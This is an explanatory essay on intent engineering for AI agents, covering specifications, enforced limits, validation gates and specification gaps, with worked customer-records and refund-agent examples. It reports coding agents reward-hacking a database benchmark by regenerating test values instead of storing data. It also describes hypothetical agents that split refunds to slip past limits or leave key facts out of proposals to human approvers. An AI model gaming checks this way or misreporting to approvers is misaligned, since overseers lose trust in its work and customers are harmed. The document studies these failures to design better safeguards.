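# Intent engineering for AI agents: specifying behaviour so that validators need not catch every defect

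## Agent specifications, tool authority and validation gates

Intent engineering is the practice of writing down what an AI agent should achieve, what it must leave alone, what it may decide for itself and when it must stop, and giving it tools that fit those instructions. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Intent engineering aims to prevent unwanted behaviour, whereas test suites, code review and approval prompts are used to accept or reject something the agent has already produced.

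*Intent* is what the responsible people want. A *specification* is everything people write to tell an agent what to do: the goal, scope (the systems, data and actions that belong to the task), priorities, limits, and conditions for stopping or asking. It records intent incompletely, and both the agent and whoever checks its work often have little other information about that intent.

### How an agent acts

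At each step, the application that hosts the agent gives the language model a text containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, a description of each available tool, and the results of earlier steps. The model answers either in prose or with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, when a Claude model requests a tool, the application, or for some tools Anthropic's servers, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model never runs anything itself. It reads the updated conversation and produces its next step. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or reaches another stopping condition, such as a limit on output length.

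The model receives a tool's description but never its code, and the description may not match what the code does. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's author can label it "read-only" or "destructive" (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). These labels are only hints, and applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The software that executes the call also needs a credential, such as a database login, and the credential determines which operations the database will carry out. *Tool authority* is what the agent's tools, credentials and network access make possible, whatever the specification contains. It can easily exceed what the task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security foundation's list of the main risks in language-model applications, describes a tool meant only to read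 data that logs in with an account that can also update, insert and delete it. The text given to the model may not show these extra permissions.

### The same request with two credentials

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clean up old customer records", and the agent's only tool sends queries to the customer database. With a read-only login, the agent can list accounts that have placed no order for five years, but the database will reject any attempt to delete them. With a login that permits deletion, the same model given the same instruction could delete four thousand rows, including some for customers with open invoices. The instruction alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

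If the agent keeps the login that can delete records but the instruction becomes, "List customers with no order since January 2021. Delete nothing; I will choose," a model that follows it leaves the table intact, though it could have emptied it. Authority determines the worst an agent can do but is little guide to what it usually does. Wording and authority together still don't fully determine behaviour, because when an instruction uses the word "old", one model may ask what it means while another picks a date and proceeds.

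Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how an instruction's wording affects coding agents when their tools stay the same. They built 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository, and wrote each instruction in 32 variants. They ran five combinations of model and agent software with confirmation prompts switched off. When the instruction named its target exactly, the agent did what was intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the target was vaguest ("the old one", where several candidates fit), that share fell to 8.6%, and the agent touched a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which it acted. Cues that the operation would affect a shared or production system hardly changed how often agents acted, which was in 64.0% of runs with the cues and 65.5% without them.

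The choice of model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in 38% to 45% of its runs, depending on the surrounding software, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. None of the models tested is among the strongest now available, so current rates may differ. The difference between named and unnamed targets is the more useful result. It suggests that "old customer records" is dangerous mainly because it does not identify the records.

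### Three levers

People who deploy an agent can change the specification, the enforced limits or the validation gates. A *written rule* such as "delete nothing" is part of the specification, and the model might not follow it. An *enforced limit* is software outside the model that blocks the action, as the read-only login does. OWASP recommends enforced limits, with the downstream system authorising every request itself rather than relying on a language model to decide what is allowed. Excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's updated list (2026).

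A *validation gate* accepts or rejects a plan, a proposed action or an output after the agent has produced it. The manager who reads the list of customers before anyone deletes them is a gate, and so is an automated permission check. Gates can make finer distinctions than limits. A database login that allows an agent to delete customers also allows it to delete the wrong ones, whereas a reviewer can check the names. But the reviewer has to work out what the user meant, often from no better information than the agent had.

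*Intent Contracts* (2026) describes how an agent can exceed its authority without malice. The agent settles on an interpretation of the request, writes a command, and executes more than the user authorised. A permission check must then reconstruct that interpretation from the command and the user's words. The paper proposes making the agent state its goal and scope and quote the user verbatim before anything runs. A small trusted model then judges what the user authorised and writes the tool call itself. Software can verify that the quotation is genuine, but not that the quoted words authorise the step. For example, an agent could accurately quote "clean up old customer records", and it would be as hard as before to decide whether those words authorise a given step.

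### What a passed check establishes

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026) offer a notation for this problem in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They wrote the notation for software that agents build. The right-hand column below applies it to the invented case.

| Symbol | Meaning in software development | Customer-records example |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | Stakeholder intent: what the responsible people want | Remove records nobody needs; keep those that finance, the law or current customers require |
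| *R* | Requirements: the recorded part of that intent | "Clean up old customer records", plus the system prompt |
| *W* | The real world in which the software runs | The live database and everything that depends on it |
| *M* | The environment model: conditions assumed during design and testing | A small test copy, and the belief that a backup exists |
| *P* | The implementation: code and configuration | A deletion script, or a sequence of tool calls |
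| *E* | The evaluator: whatever accepts or rejects *P* | A check that inactive accounts are gone and no query failed |

The "model" in *M* is a picture of the environment and has nothing to do with the language model. During development *R*, *M* and *E* stay fixed while the agent revises *P* until

E(P, R, M) = pass.

At best, a pass shows that *P* satisfies *R* under the conditions that *M* represents. The people responsible want to know that *P* satisfies *I* in *W*. To conclude this from a pass, they must also assume that *R* captures *I* and that *M* represents *W* in every respect that matters. A *requirement gap* is a failure of the first assumption, and a *model gap* is a failure of the second. Running the evaluator again, or more carefully, tests neither assumption because the evaluator takes *R* and *M* as given.

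Suppose nobody wrote down that sales records must be kept for seven years for the tax office. The script deletes them and still passes, because of a requirement gap. Suppose instead that deleting a customer also deletes their invoices in the live database, but not in the test copy. The script passes again, this time because of a model gap.

An *evaluation gap* is a more ordinary fault, in which *E* accepts a *P* that violates *R* under conditions *M* already includes. For example, the requirements state that customers with open invoices must stay, and the test copy contains one, but the check does not cover that customer. Someone can repair this by writing the missing check, without learning anything new about the business or the live system. For fixed *R* and *M*, a sound formal proof closes the evaluation gap completely, and engineers have produced such proofs for real systems, including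 the operating-system kernel seL4. Such a proof still certifies the wrong thing if the requirements are wrong.

Krentsel and colleagues call it a *false acceptance* when *E* passes a *P* that would violate *I* under some relevant condition in *W*. A false acceptance may do no harm for years if that condition doesn't arise. Harm can also occur without a false acceptance. For example, a program that was acceptable when it passed can fail after a driver update cuts its available memory.

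Other papers define the gaps differently. *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses "intent gap" for the whole distance between what a user means and what a program does. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, count four gaps. They call the distance between specification and program the "conformance gap", and use "evaluation gap" only for how far success on tests the builder can see exceeds success on hidden tests. They agree that verification alone cannot close the requirement and model gaps, which they assign to human approval and evidence from live operation.

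### From programs to actions

The framework assumes a fixed *P*, such as a program in a repository that *E* can test before its owners decide whether to deploy it. When an agent works directly on the live customer table, executing an action deploys it, so a gate must judge the proposed call before it runs, or the agent must rehearse on a copy. The sequence of calls may also differ between runs under identical instructions, so one acceptable run is weaker evidence than one tested version of a program.

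Requirements for an agent's actions must also cover more than the end state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this principle to scoring agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. Each test case lists goal conditions and the write operations the user has authorised. The scorer replays the agent's successful writes from the starting state and reports separately whether they met the goal and whether they were authorised. An agent that removed exactly the right customer records, but also emailed those customers to announce it, would meet the goal and fail on authorisation.

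An agent's tool permissions are also better treated as a separate control than as part of *M*. Krentsel and colleagues map an agent's surroundings onto their symbols: the task description serves as *R*, the tools, permissions and environment determine *M*, and the tests implement *E*. That mapping works for judging whether a test environment resembles the live one. But for an acting agent, a credential is also a fact about the world that its owner can change. Replacing the login that allows deletion with a read-only one prevents the deletion without improving anyone's understanding of the environment.

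### A database that stored nothing

Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group of authors, give the best-documented case of both gaps at once in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. They built Jitskit, a pipeline in which language-model agents write an entire key-value store, a simple database where a client stores a value under a key and later retrieves it. The agents received a specification of the required properties, the hardware and the expected workload. They revised their program repeatedly, and the pipeline tested each version for correctness and measured its throughput in operations per second.

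After about twelve iterations without progress, throughput rose roughly sixfold. Surprised by the size of the gain, a human reviewer read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the function that should have fetched stored data. The widely used YCSB benchmark computed its test values by a fixed formula from the key and a small seed. Instead of storing the values, the agent's program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a client asked for it. Every answer matched what the client had written, byte for byte, so the correctness checks passed.

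The paper's sample specification shows how much memory such a trick can save. It calls for 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes of data, within a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. The same number of 16-byte seeds takes 4 gigabytes, so everything fits in memory, which removes the need for slow disk access. A client who stored a photograph or a postal address would never have got it back, since no formula regenerates those.

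Krentsel and colleagues find a requirement gap here, because the specification did not state that the store must keep whatever values clients supply. They also find a model gap, because the test values were predictable and real ones are not. The search selected a program because its unwanted behaviour improved the measured objective, which they class as *reward hacking*. Reward hacking requires no intent to deceive. They distinguish it from *hallucination*, in which an agent acts on a requirement or assumption it has made up, such as a programming interface that does not exist.

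They recommend both adding the missing requirement and replacing the predictable test values with realistic ones, because neither repair would close the other gap. Against this particular trick, changing the values looks stronger, since values with hidden randomness make recomputation fail the existing tests even if nobody has written the rule. With the old values still in place, a written rule would depend on the agent to follow it or on a reviewer to notice a violation. Liu and colleagues fixed the evaluation by adding randomness that changes with every run and tests that restart the program or put its memory under pressure. The written requirement is still useful against later shortcuts, whose form nobody can predict.

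In another episode from the same project, changing the specification's wording was enough. The specification gave an "8 GB memory budget", and the first workable program took all 8 gigabytes while idle, then ran out of memory within thirty seconds of the test. The author had assumed that any reasonable engineer would leave some room. After the team added an explicit field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free. The agent had failed because it lacked this information, and no shortcut to a higher score was involved.

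Whether code is judged a defect or an optimisation can depend on the written specification. On a recorded workload from Meta, an agent removed the hash function, which spreads keys across memory, because the keys in that recording happened to be closely packed whole numbers. With ordinary keys, the program would have silently returned wrong data. But Liu and colleagues add that if the deployment really does have closely packed keys, people should state this in the workload description, which would make the same code a legitimate optimisation.

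### More reviewers, same documents

Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding reviewers may not catch a defect like the key-value store's missing storage, even though agents can read code as easily as they write it. Reviewers who share the same requirements, environment model, tests and context judge the program against the same premises. Ten of them might well find a race condition or a suspicious dependency, but they can all overlook the same omission because they bring no new evidence about what the stakeholders want or what the live system is like. The human who caught the missing storage had a general sense of what a database is for and how large a speed gain is believable.

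Reviewers can also share blind spots because they make the same mistakes, whatever documents they hold. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 human annotators. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

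n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset φ was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Labelling sentences is very different from reviewing code or tool calls, so the two-vote figure should not be applied to those tasks, but a panel reviewing them would probably still be worth fewer independent votes than it has judges.

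An experiment by Sion and April gives reason for less pessimism, because a reviewer with the same specification, and even the same underlying model, caught faults that the builder's tests missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services, each with its own tests. A second session of the same model, without the first one's conversation, then wrote further tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. Pooled over five runs, the builder's tests detected 85.1% of planted faults and the fresh session's tests detected 95.4%. A verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, also detected 85.1%, but the experiment compared only one pair of models, so it cannot separate the effect of provider from that of capability. The planted faults were departures from the written specification, where Krentsel and colleagues would expect extra review to help.

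The specification-first reviewers also raised at least one open question about the text in 91.1% of runs, such as what "case-insensitive" should mean for letters outside the basic Latin alphabet. But no reviewer in any condition asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents. A missing rule is harder to notice than a vague word because often nothing in the text prompts the question. Reviewers can only raise these questions, and someone with authority over the service has to answer them.

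### Why the specification of an open system stays incomplete

Krentsel and colleagues go further and argue that, for an open and changing system, nobody can certify that the requirement gap is closed. Certifying this would mean showing that the behaviours *R* permits are exactly those the responsible people would accept in every relevant circumstance. People hold part of their intent tacitly, and find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the rule behind it. Krentsel and colleagues write that few would think to state the requirement that a store must store things, and "certainly we didn't!" People also discover what they want by watching a system work. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid one.

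Listing every case in advance would require a complete description of the world, which is the model gap again. Training a program to imitate past human judgments wouldn't solve the problem either, because the program could match every recorded judgment and still differ from people on the next case.

The model gap persists because any formal description of *W*, however detailed, is another *M*, and a proof covers only what that description admits. Real-world testing covers only the conditions that occur during the test, and some conditions, such as a large outage, are too costly or dangerous to stage. Workloads, dependencies and adversaries also change after the test. The authors acknowledge that the idea has older roots in John McCarthy's qualification problem (nobody can state every condition under which an action will have its intended result) and in the economic theory of incomplete contracts.

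The argument does not apply to bounded problems. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is (x + y) mod 256, the requirement fits on one line and there are 65,536 possible input pairs, so both gaps can be certified as closed. If they also care about power consumption or behaviour at high temperature, the requirements and the environment model must grow, and each addition can create new gaps.

The gaps may be small in a given case, and easy to narrow. One added field fixed the memory problem, and adding a date and the instruction "delete nothing" would remove most of the danger from the customer-records request. But if no list of cases is complete, a specification also needs a *stop rule*, a stated condition under which the agent must halt, hand over or ask, and that rule must also cover cases nobody listed. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent which has handled thousands of refunds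 below a hundred dollars should escalate its first four-figure one, and that when nobody is available to answer, it should keep to actions that people can reverse. For the customer records, that could mean moving the rows to an archive table and leaving the deletion to the manager.

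## The eight-part intent specification, applied to a customer support agent

A stop rule is one of eight parts in Paweł Huryn's template for agent specifications, which he publishes in the product-management newsletter Product Compass. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, dates the first version to 13 January 2026. On 24 February, the commentator Nate B. Jones brought the term "intent engineering" to a wider audience with a video, *Prompt Engineering Is Dead. Context Engineering Is Dying*.

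Jones presents intent engineering as the successor to prompt engineering, which is wording a single request, and context engineering, which is choosing what information the model sees. An essay by Jones in Nate's Newsletter, *Klarna saved $60 million and broke its company*, describes intent engineering as telling AI "what to want". Jones means putting a company's goals, values, trade-offs and decision boundaries into a form that agents can read and act on, without changing the model itself.

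Vishnyakova defines the term in much the same way and traces the need for it to the principal–agent problem in economics, where someone acting on another's behalf tends to favour whatever is easiest to measure. Several authors arrived at similar schemes in early 2026, which Vishnyakova takes as confirmation that the scheme reflects the field. I consider this agreement weak evidence, because they were writing about a fashionable subject within weeks of one another and may have borrowed each other's ideas.

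The second, narrower sense of the term is removing the causes of defects before the agent runs, which Huryn also argues for. An agent with a dangerous tool may misuse it even if nobody has yet seen it happen, so counting observed failures, as teams usually do, can miss the risk. The two senses cover different problems. An agent that deletes the wrong customer's record has a defect whatever the company's strategy is, while an agent that answers every ticket correctly but curtly may have no defect and still damage a business that competes on service.

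### The eight parts

The version of 22 July 2026 starts with *strategy*, a few lines describing the market, what the company offers its customers and which trade-offs it accepts. The agent can look up longer documents separately. The *objective* then states the problem and why it matters. Huryn considers "Handle customer support tickets" weak, and prefers an instruction to help customers get back to work without adding to their frustration. Including the reason the problem matters helps the agent decide what to do when none of its instructions fit a ticket.

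*Desired outcomes* are two to four observable states that indicate success. They describe the customer's situation rather than the agent's activity, and people must be able to verify them without relying on the agent's own report. In Huryn's example, the customer confirms that the issue is resolved, rates the conversation as helpful and opens no further ticket on the topic within 24 hours.

*Health metrics* are measures that must not get worse while the agent pursues its objective. An agent told to reduce escalations could comply by keeping cases it should pass on, so a health metric would also cover escalation quality. In one of Huryn's examples, the agent is told to be more conservative if customer satisfaction, which must stay above 4.2, is trending down. The agent cannot see that trend unless the application supplies it, and Huryn's full worked example leaves out the numbers to avoid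 implying that it can.

*Organisational context* describes the agent's surroundings, such as the human team that takes over difficult tickets and the kind of customer who writes in. It informs judgment but never triggers or blocks an action. Huryn wants each rule to belong to exactly one part, yet the ranking "Trust > Speed > Cost" appears under context in one example and under strategy in another. The label makes little difference to the model's behaviour, since both parts are input as text, but it matters more for maintenance because people may change the ranking in one place and forget the other.

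*Constraints* come in two kinds. "Steering" constraints are rules written in the prompt. "Hard" constraints operate in the software around the model, and Huryn advises putting any constraint that matters there. Hard constraints include both enforced limits, such as tool restrictions, and validation gates, such as output checks and human approval.

*Autonomy boundaries* sort decisions by risk into four zones. The agent acts freely when an action is reversible and low-risk. It can make changes visible to users only if they are logged and can be undone. For sensitive decisions, it proposes an action and carries it out only after a person approves. For legal commitments, irreversible changes and payments, it only recommends an action, and a person carries it out.

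*Stop rules* state when the agent must halt, escalate or finish. In the worked example, the agent escalates when its confidence falls below 0.6 and halts when it falls below 0.5 twice in a row. These rules overlap, because the first reading below 0.5 already requires escalation, and a second can occur only if the agent continues anyway. If the model reports its own confidence, the rules also rely on the kind of self-report that Huryn rules out for outcomes. A rule based on something software can detect, such as the size of a payment, avoids that problem.

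### What the /goal commands cover

OpenAI added a command called /goal to its coding agent, Codex, on 30 April 2026, and Anthropic added one to Claude Code on 12 May. The user states a measurable completion condition, and the agent works on its own until an evaluator model judges that the agent has met the condition or cannot meet it. The command therefore combines a line of specification with a validation gate.

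Huryn counts /goal as covering two of the eight parts, the objective and the desired outcomes, though it seems able to cover others. One of Huryn's sample goals, "ship auth without breaking existing sessions", specifies a new login system and requires that people already logged in stay logged in. The second requirement is a health metric. A user can put almost anything into the condition, but the command doesn't prompt the user for the missing parts.

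The command doesn't add enforced limits either, so the agent keeps whatever file permissions and network access it already had. Its only stop rule is for completion, with none for halting or escalating. Huryn gave Claude Code version 2.1.139 a goal that required the agent to ask the user three questions and get answers. The evaluator ran after every turn, seven times in total, without waiting for a reply. For Codex, Huryn cites bug reports in which the agent repeated its questions about 150 times or hung. Anthropic and OpenAI update these products often and may have fixed these faults. The underlying conflict is more general, because a completion condition pushes the agent to continue when a stop rule requires it to wait.

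### A refund agent, before and after

In Huryn's worked example, the support agent may not promise refunds, and a person handles every refund. Suppose instead that an online kitchenware shop wants its agent to pay small refunds. Its first system prompt reads: "You are a friendly support agent. Resolve problems quickly and keep customers happy. Give refunds where appropriate." The refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and its credential lets it pay any amount on any order. The shop relies entirely on the prompt's written rules and has no enforced limits or gates.

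In the rewritten version below, text in quotation marks is in the prompt, and the other lines describe software or staff. Goals count as written rules here.

| Line | Part of the framework | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers' trust matters more than speed, and speed more than cost." | Strategy | Written rule |
| "Put right what went wrong with the order, so that the customer need not write again." | Objective | Written rule |
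| "Success means the customer confirms the fix and opens no second ticket about it within seven days." | Desired outcomes | Written rule |
| "Never give a refund just to end a conversation." | Health metrics | Written rule |
| "Staff take over any ticket you pass on and can read the whole conversation." | Organisational context | Written rule |
| "You may refund up to $50 if goods arrive damaged, late or not at all." | Autonomy boundaries | Written rule |
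| The refund tool rejects amounts above $50 or above the price paid, and any second refund on the same order. | Constraints | Enforced limit |
| "For a larger refund, write a proposal with the evidence and wait." | Autonomy boundaries | Written rule |
| A member of staff approves or rejects each proposal. | Constraints | Gate |
| Only staff accounts can pay more than $50. | Constraints | Enforced limit |
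| "If the customer mentions injury or legal action, offer nothing, admit nothing and hand over." | Stop rules | Written rule |
| Software searches incoming messages for words such as "lawyer" and, on a match, locks the refund tool and alerts staff. | Constraints | Enforced limit |
| A second model blocks draft replies that admit fault or promise money the tool has not paid. | Constraints | Gate |

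The first ticket concerns an $18 mug that arrived broken, with a photograph. Both versions of the agent would probably refund $18, so the rewrite doesn't help the shop on this ticket, but it does reduce what a mistake can cost. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and requests $1,800, the new tool rejects the request, where the old one would have paid it. But the tool can't check whether the mug really broke. Only the written rule requires the agent to consider the reason for a refund, so a customer with a convincing old photograph still gets $18. Someone with forty orders could do this forty times, because the shop set a limit per order and forgot to set one per customer.

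In the second ticket, a customer wants a full $1,900 refund for an oven with a dented side and intends to keep the oven. Under the first prompt, "keep customers happy" favours paying, and "where appropriate" gives no criterion for deciding, so one model may ask for a photograph while another sends the money. Under the rewritten version, an agent that follows its instructions writes a proposal and waits, and one that ignores them and requests $1,900 gets an error.

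The agent could still request $50 as a first instalment. The tool would pay it because the amount is within the limit, even though nobody meant the small-refund rule to cover this case. The staff member's approval can fail in a different way. If the agent writes "oven arrived damaged, full refund requested" in its proposal and leaves out that the customer is keeping the oven, the staff member may well approve it. The agent's summary, rather than the staff member's carelessness, would have caused this false acceptance. Requiring the proposal to include the customer's original message would help.

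The third customer writes that a pressure cooker's lid flew off and burned her hand, that she wants her $40 back, and that her lawyer will be in touch. The first agent might apologise, call the product faulty and refund the $40. The refund is small and below the new ceiling, but the reply could serve as an admission in a later claim. In the rewritten version, the filter finds "lawyer", locks the tool and alerts staff, whatever the model does.

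If she had written "my sister handles cases like this for a living", the word search would have found nothing. The written stop rule could still work, because a language model can recognise a legal threat that contains no legal vocabulary. If the model misses it too, the check on draft replies may still block the apology. The rule is therefore worth writing down even where software also enforces it, since the word search is reliable only for the words on its list.

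A prohibition on promising refunds needs a check on the text the agent sends as well as a limit on the refund tool, because an agent without the tool can still promise a refund. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, recounts that an Air Canada chatbot once invented a refund policy while talking to a customer. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the bot did, but had to give back $880 anyway.

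### Klarna as the standard illustration

Most accounts of intent engineering eventually mention Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company. Duignan's *Nate Jones's 'Intent Engineering' Is DoView Outcomes Modeling* quotes Jones's explanation that Klarna's support agent optimised for fast resolution because it could measure speed. Nobody had encoded what mattered more, such as brand trust and the value of a long customer relationship, and Klarna then had to hire people again.

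On 27 February 2024, Klarna announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement from it. OpenAI's *Klarna* reports that in the first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, customers finished in under two minutes, down from eleven, satisfaction was equal to that for human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

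In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said those 700 agents worked for outside suppliers, and the $40 million was the difference between Klarna's budget for suppliers and what it now expected to spend on them. He also said it was important that customers could still choose to speak to a human.

The tone changed in a May 2025 Bloomberg interview, which The Star carried as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Siemiatkowski said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". Klarna was piloting a new kind of remote support worker, with two people working so far, and hoped eventually to replace the few thousand human agents it still outsourced.

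Klarna kept using the assistant, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that "we're very much still AI-first". According to CX Dive, the assistant's workload rose to the equivalent of 853 agents by the third quarter of 2025, when Klarna put the total saving at $60 million. Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?* reports that the workload had reached the equivalent of 1,000 agents by August 2026. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reports that in February 2026 Siemiatkowski still expected the company to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030.

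"Missing intent" explains these facts rather poorly. In 2024 Siemiatkowski discussed satisfaction, repeat inquiries and how often the assistant made mistakes compared with humans. Klarna probably wouldn't have tracked these measures, which are very close to Huryn's health metrics, if nobody there had recorded that quality mattered. The public accounts don't include the assistant's instructions, so the claim that it pursued speed is a guess. The engineer and writer Gergely Orosz, who tried it in 2024, found that it recited documentation and passed him to a human quickly, without making things up. That sounds more like an agent with a cautious escalation rule than one pursuing fast resolutions.

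A deliberate decision about cost is a better explanation. Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant launched, and then to $203 million in 2024, according to figures in Fintech Takes. Management was already cutting costs, and Siemiatkowski's explanation was about how people had weighed cost when they organised the service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, likewise told CX Dive that Klarna "overpivoted to cost containment". A line in the prompt ranking trust above cost would have changed little if managers put cost first.

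It is unclear whether "lower quality" referred mainly to the assistant. *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (Floyd March, 2025) describes a later interview in which Siemiatkowski criticised the outsourced human agents for limited product knowledge and rigid templates. As a remedy, he announced better human support for complex problems, with the assistant still handling the simple ones.

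Vishnyakova offers a more careful version of the intent reading, in which Klarna lacked both context and intent. The assistant probably could not see enough customer history, and the company never formalised how to balance savings against loyalty. But Vishnyakova later writes that the assistant had the data and lacked only the goal, and gives no evidence from inside Klarna for either explanation.

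The intent explanation is still partly plausible. Klarna reported steady satisfaction in the same month as the "lower quality" interview, while Leggett reported complaints about generic answers to harder questions. Both can be true if Klarna tracked average satisfaction. Suppose that humans score 4.4 on every kind of ticket, and that an assistant scores 4.6 on the simple 90% and 2.6 on the difficult 10%. The assistant's average is also 4.4, so the dashboard would show no change even though one customer in ten was much less satisfied. A specification that set a separate minimum score for difficult tickets would expose this. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it happened at Klarna.

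### Is it new, and does it work?

Duignan objects that intent engineering is outcomes planning under another name. Duignan's method, DoView, has been in use for more than two decades. It sets out a strategy as boxes on a page, with actions on the left and their intended results on the right. Duignan thinks a diagram for Klarna's agent would have contained "resolve calls faster" but no box for brand trust, and that any reviewer could have spotted the omission.

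Huryn largely concedes that the framework descends from earlier management methods. Its first five parts follow a pattern that Product Compass attributes to objectives and key results (a common way of setting company goals), Netflix's management style and Marty Cagan's writing on product teams. The parts added for agents are constraints, autonomy boundaries and stop rules. Even these have precedents, since companies have long given employees spending limits and told them when to call the legal department. But employees arrive with a good deal of unwritten knowledge, whereas an agent has only what the text, its training and its tools supply. Duignan's proposal for agents therefore adds a second, machine-readable diagram with the authorised actions and escalation thresholds that the version for human readers leaves out.

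Huryn and Duignan disagree about measurement. Huryn wants outcomes that someone can measure or verify. Duignan wants people to state what they intend first, whether or not they can measure it yet, because otherwise the measurable goals crowd out the rest. For the refund agent, I think Duignan is right about the prompt, since "Trust matters more than speed" can guide a reply without a number attached. I think Huryn is right about the gate, because an evaluator needs something it can check.

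The lack of evidence is a more serious objection. dsebastien notes in *Intent Engineering* that the practice has little benchmark data behind it and that its gains are "projected rather than quantified at scale". Huryn cites Anthropic research which found that models taught the reasons behind good behaviour handled unfamiliar situations better than models trained on demonstrations alone. Those models learned the reasons in training, so the finding only indirectly supports adding a reason to a prompt.

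Duignan and colleagues ran a small direct test of intent diagrams on an airline customer-service task from the benchmark tau2-bench. The agent succeeded 76% of the time without a diagram and 78% with one, a difference of one success in fifty. Duignan calls this within the margin of error, and suggests that the diagram left out too much detail or that the task was too easy to need it. Either could be true, but it may also be that the diagram doesn't help. Reliably telling 76% from 78% would take roughly 7,000 runs in each condition.

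The objection applies more to some of the eight parts than to others. A tool that rejects refunds above $50 needs a software test, and language model benchmarks are irrelevant to whether it works. Among the written parts, the evidence best supports supplying specific missing facts. Agents in Ji and colleagues' experiments did far better when the instruction named its target, and one added field stopped Jitskit's agent from using all the available memory. Neither result shows that a paragraph of strategy improves a support agent's decisions, or that eight parts work better than three. Huryn's advice to use only the parts that the risk calls for is sensible, because experiments on prompt length have found that extra instructions can do harm.

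A shop could gather some evidence of its own with fairly little work. Huryn proposes giving the specification to another qualified person and seeing whether they would make the same decisions under pressure. The shop could ask someone outside the support team to decide a hundred old tickets using only the specification, then run the agent on the same tickets with a refund tool that records requests without paying them. An outsider is a better test than a colleague, because colleagues may agree only because they share knowledge that neither the prompt nor the agent contains. The specification is probably missing something if the outsider and the support team disagree on a ticket. If they agree but the agent does something else, adding text may not help, and the shop should look at the model or the tool.

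## How much to write down: experiments with missing and excessive instructions

The kitchenware shop's rewritten prompt has eight lines and doesn't cover which language to reply in, what to do when two people claim the same order, or whether to mention that a replacement is out of stock. A capable model might handle these sensibly without instructions, but it might not, and each added line gives it one more instruction to follow. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems by giving models different subsets of the same requirements.

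### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

The experiment used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each task had 20 plausible requirements, such as pointing out visa rules or keeping a code explanation under 500 words. Some came from prompts that developers had published, and GPT-4o generated the rest, partly by reviewing the output of smaller models for flaws. Human annotators then picked those they considered important.

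Each requirement had its own automated validator, either a short program or a language model following a written checking plan. A human reviewer checked a sample of the validators' verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and the researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. The validators checked every output against all 20 requirements, including the ten the prompt left out.

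Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt left it out. Even so, in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as avoiding special characters, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it could affect a planned activity. It was 65.2% for requirements from developers' existing prompts, so developers seem to write many instructions for things the model would do anyway.

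Models met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. Across prompts, the rate at which a model met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them. When Yang and colleagues removed the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones.

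Model updates made this worse. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, the rate at which a model met an unstated requirement fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that readers could easily skim. At the 5.9% rate, a product that relies on 20 unstated requirements should expect a drop of that size in about one of them after an update. Probably nobody will be checking for it, because the requirement was never written down.

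Reading sample outputs is a slow way to discover such requirements. Yang and colleagues calculate how many independent examples a developer must read to notice a violation with probability *p*ₛ:

N = log(1 − pₛ) / log(1 − p_relevant · p_violated · p_noticed).

The three factors in the product are the chance that the requirement applies to an example, the chance that the model then violates it, and the chance that the developer notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of examples and the model violates it half the time, a developer who never overlooks a violation needs to read 29 examples to have a 95% chance of finding one. If one ticket in a hundred at the kitchenware shop mentions an injury and the agent mishandles half of those, the same developer would have to read about 600 tickets for the same chance.

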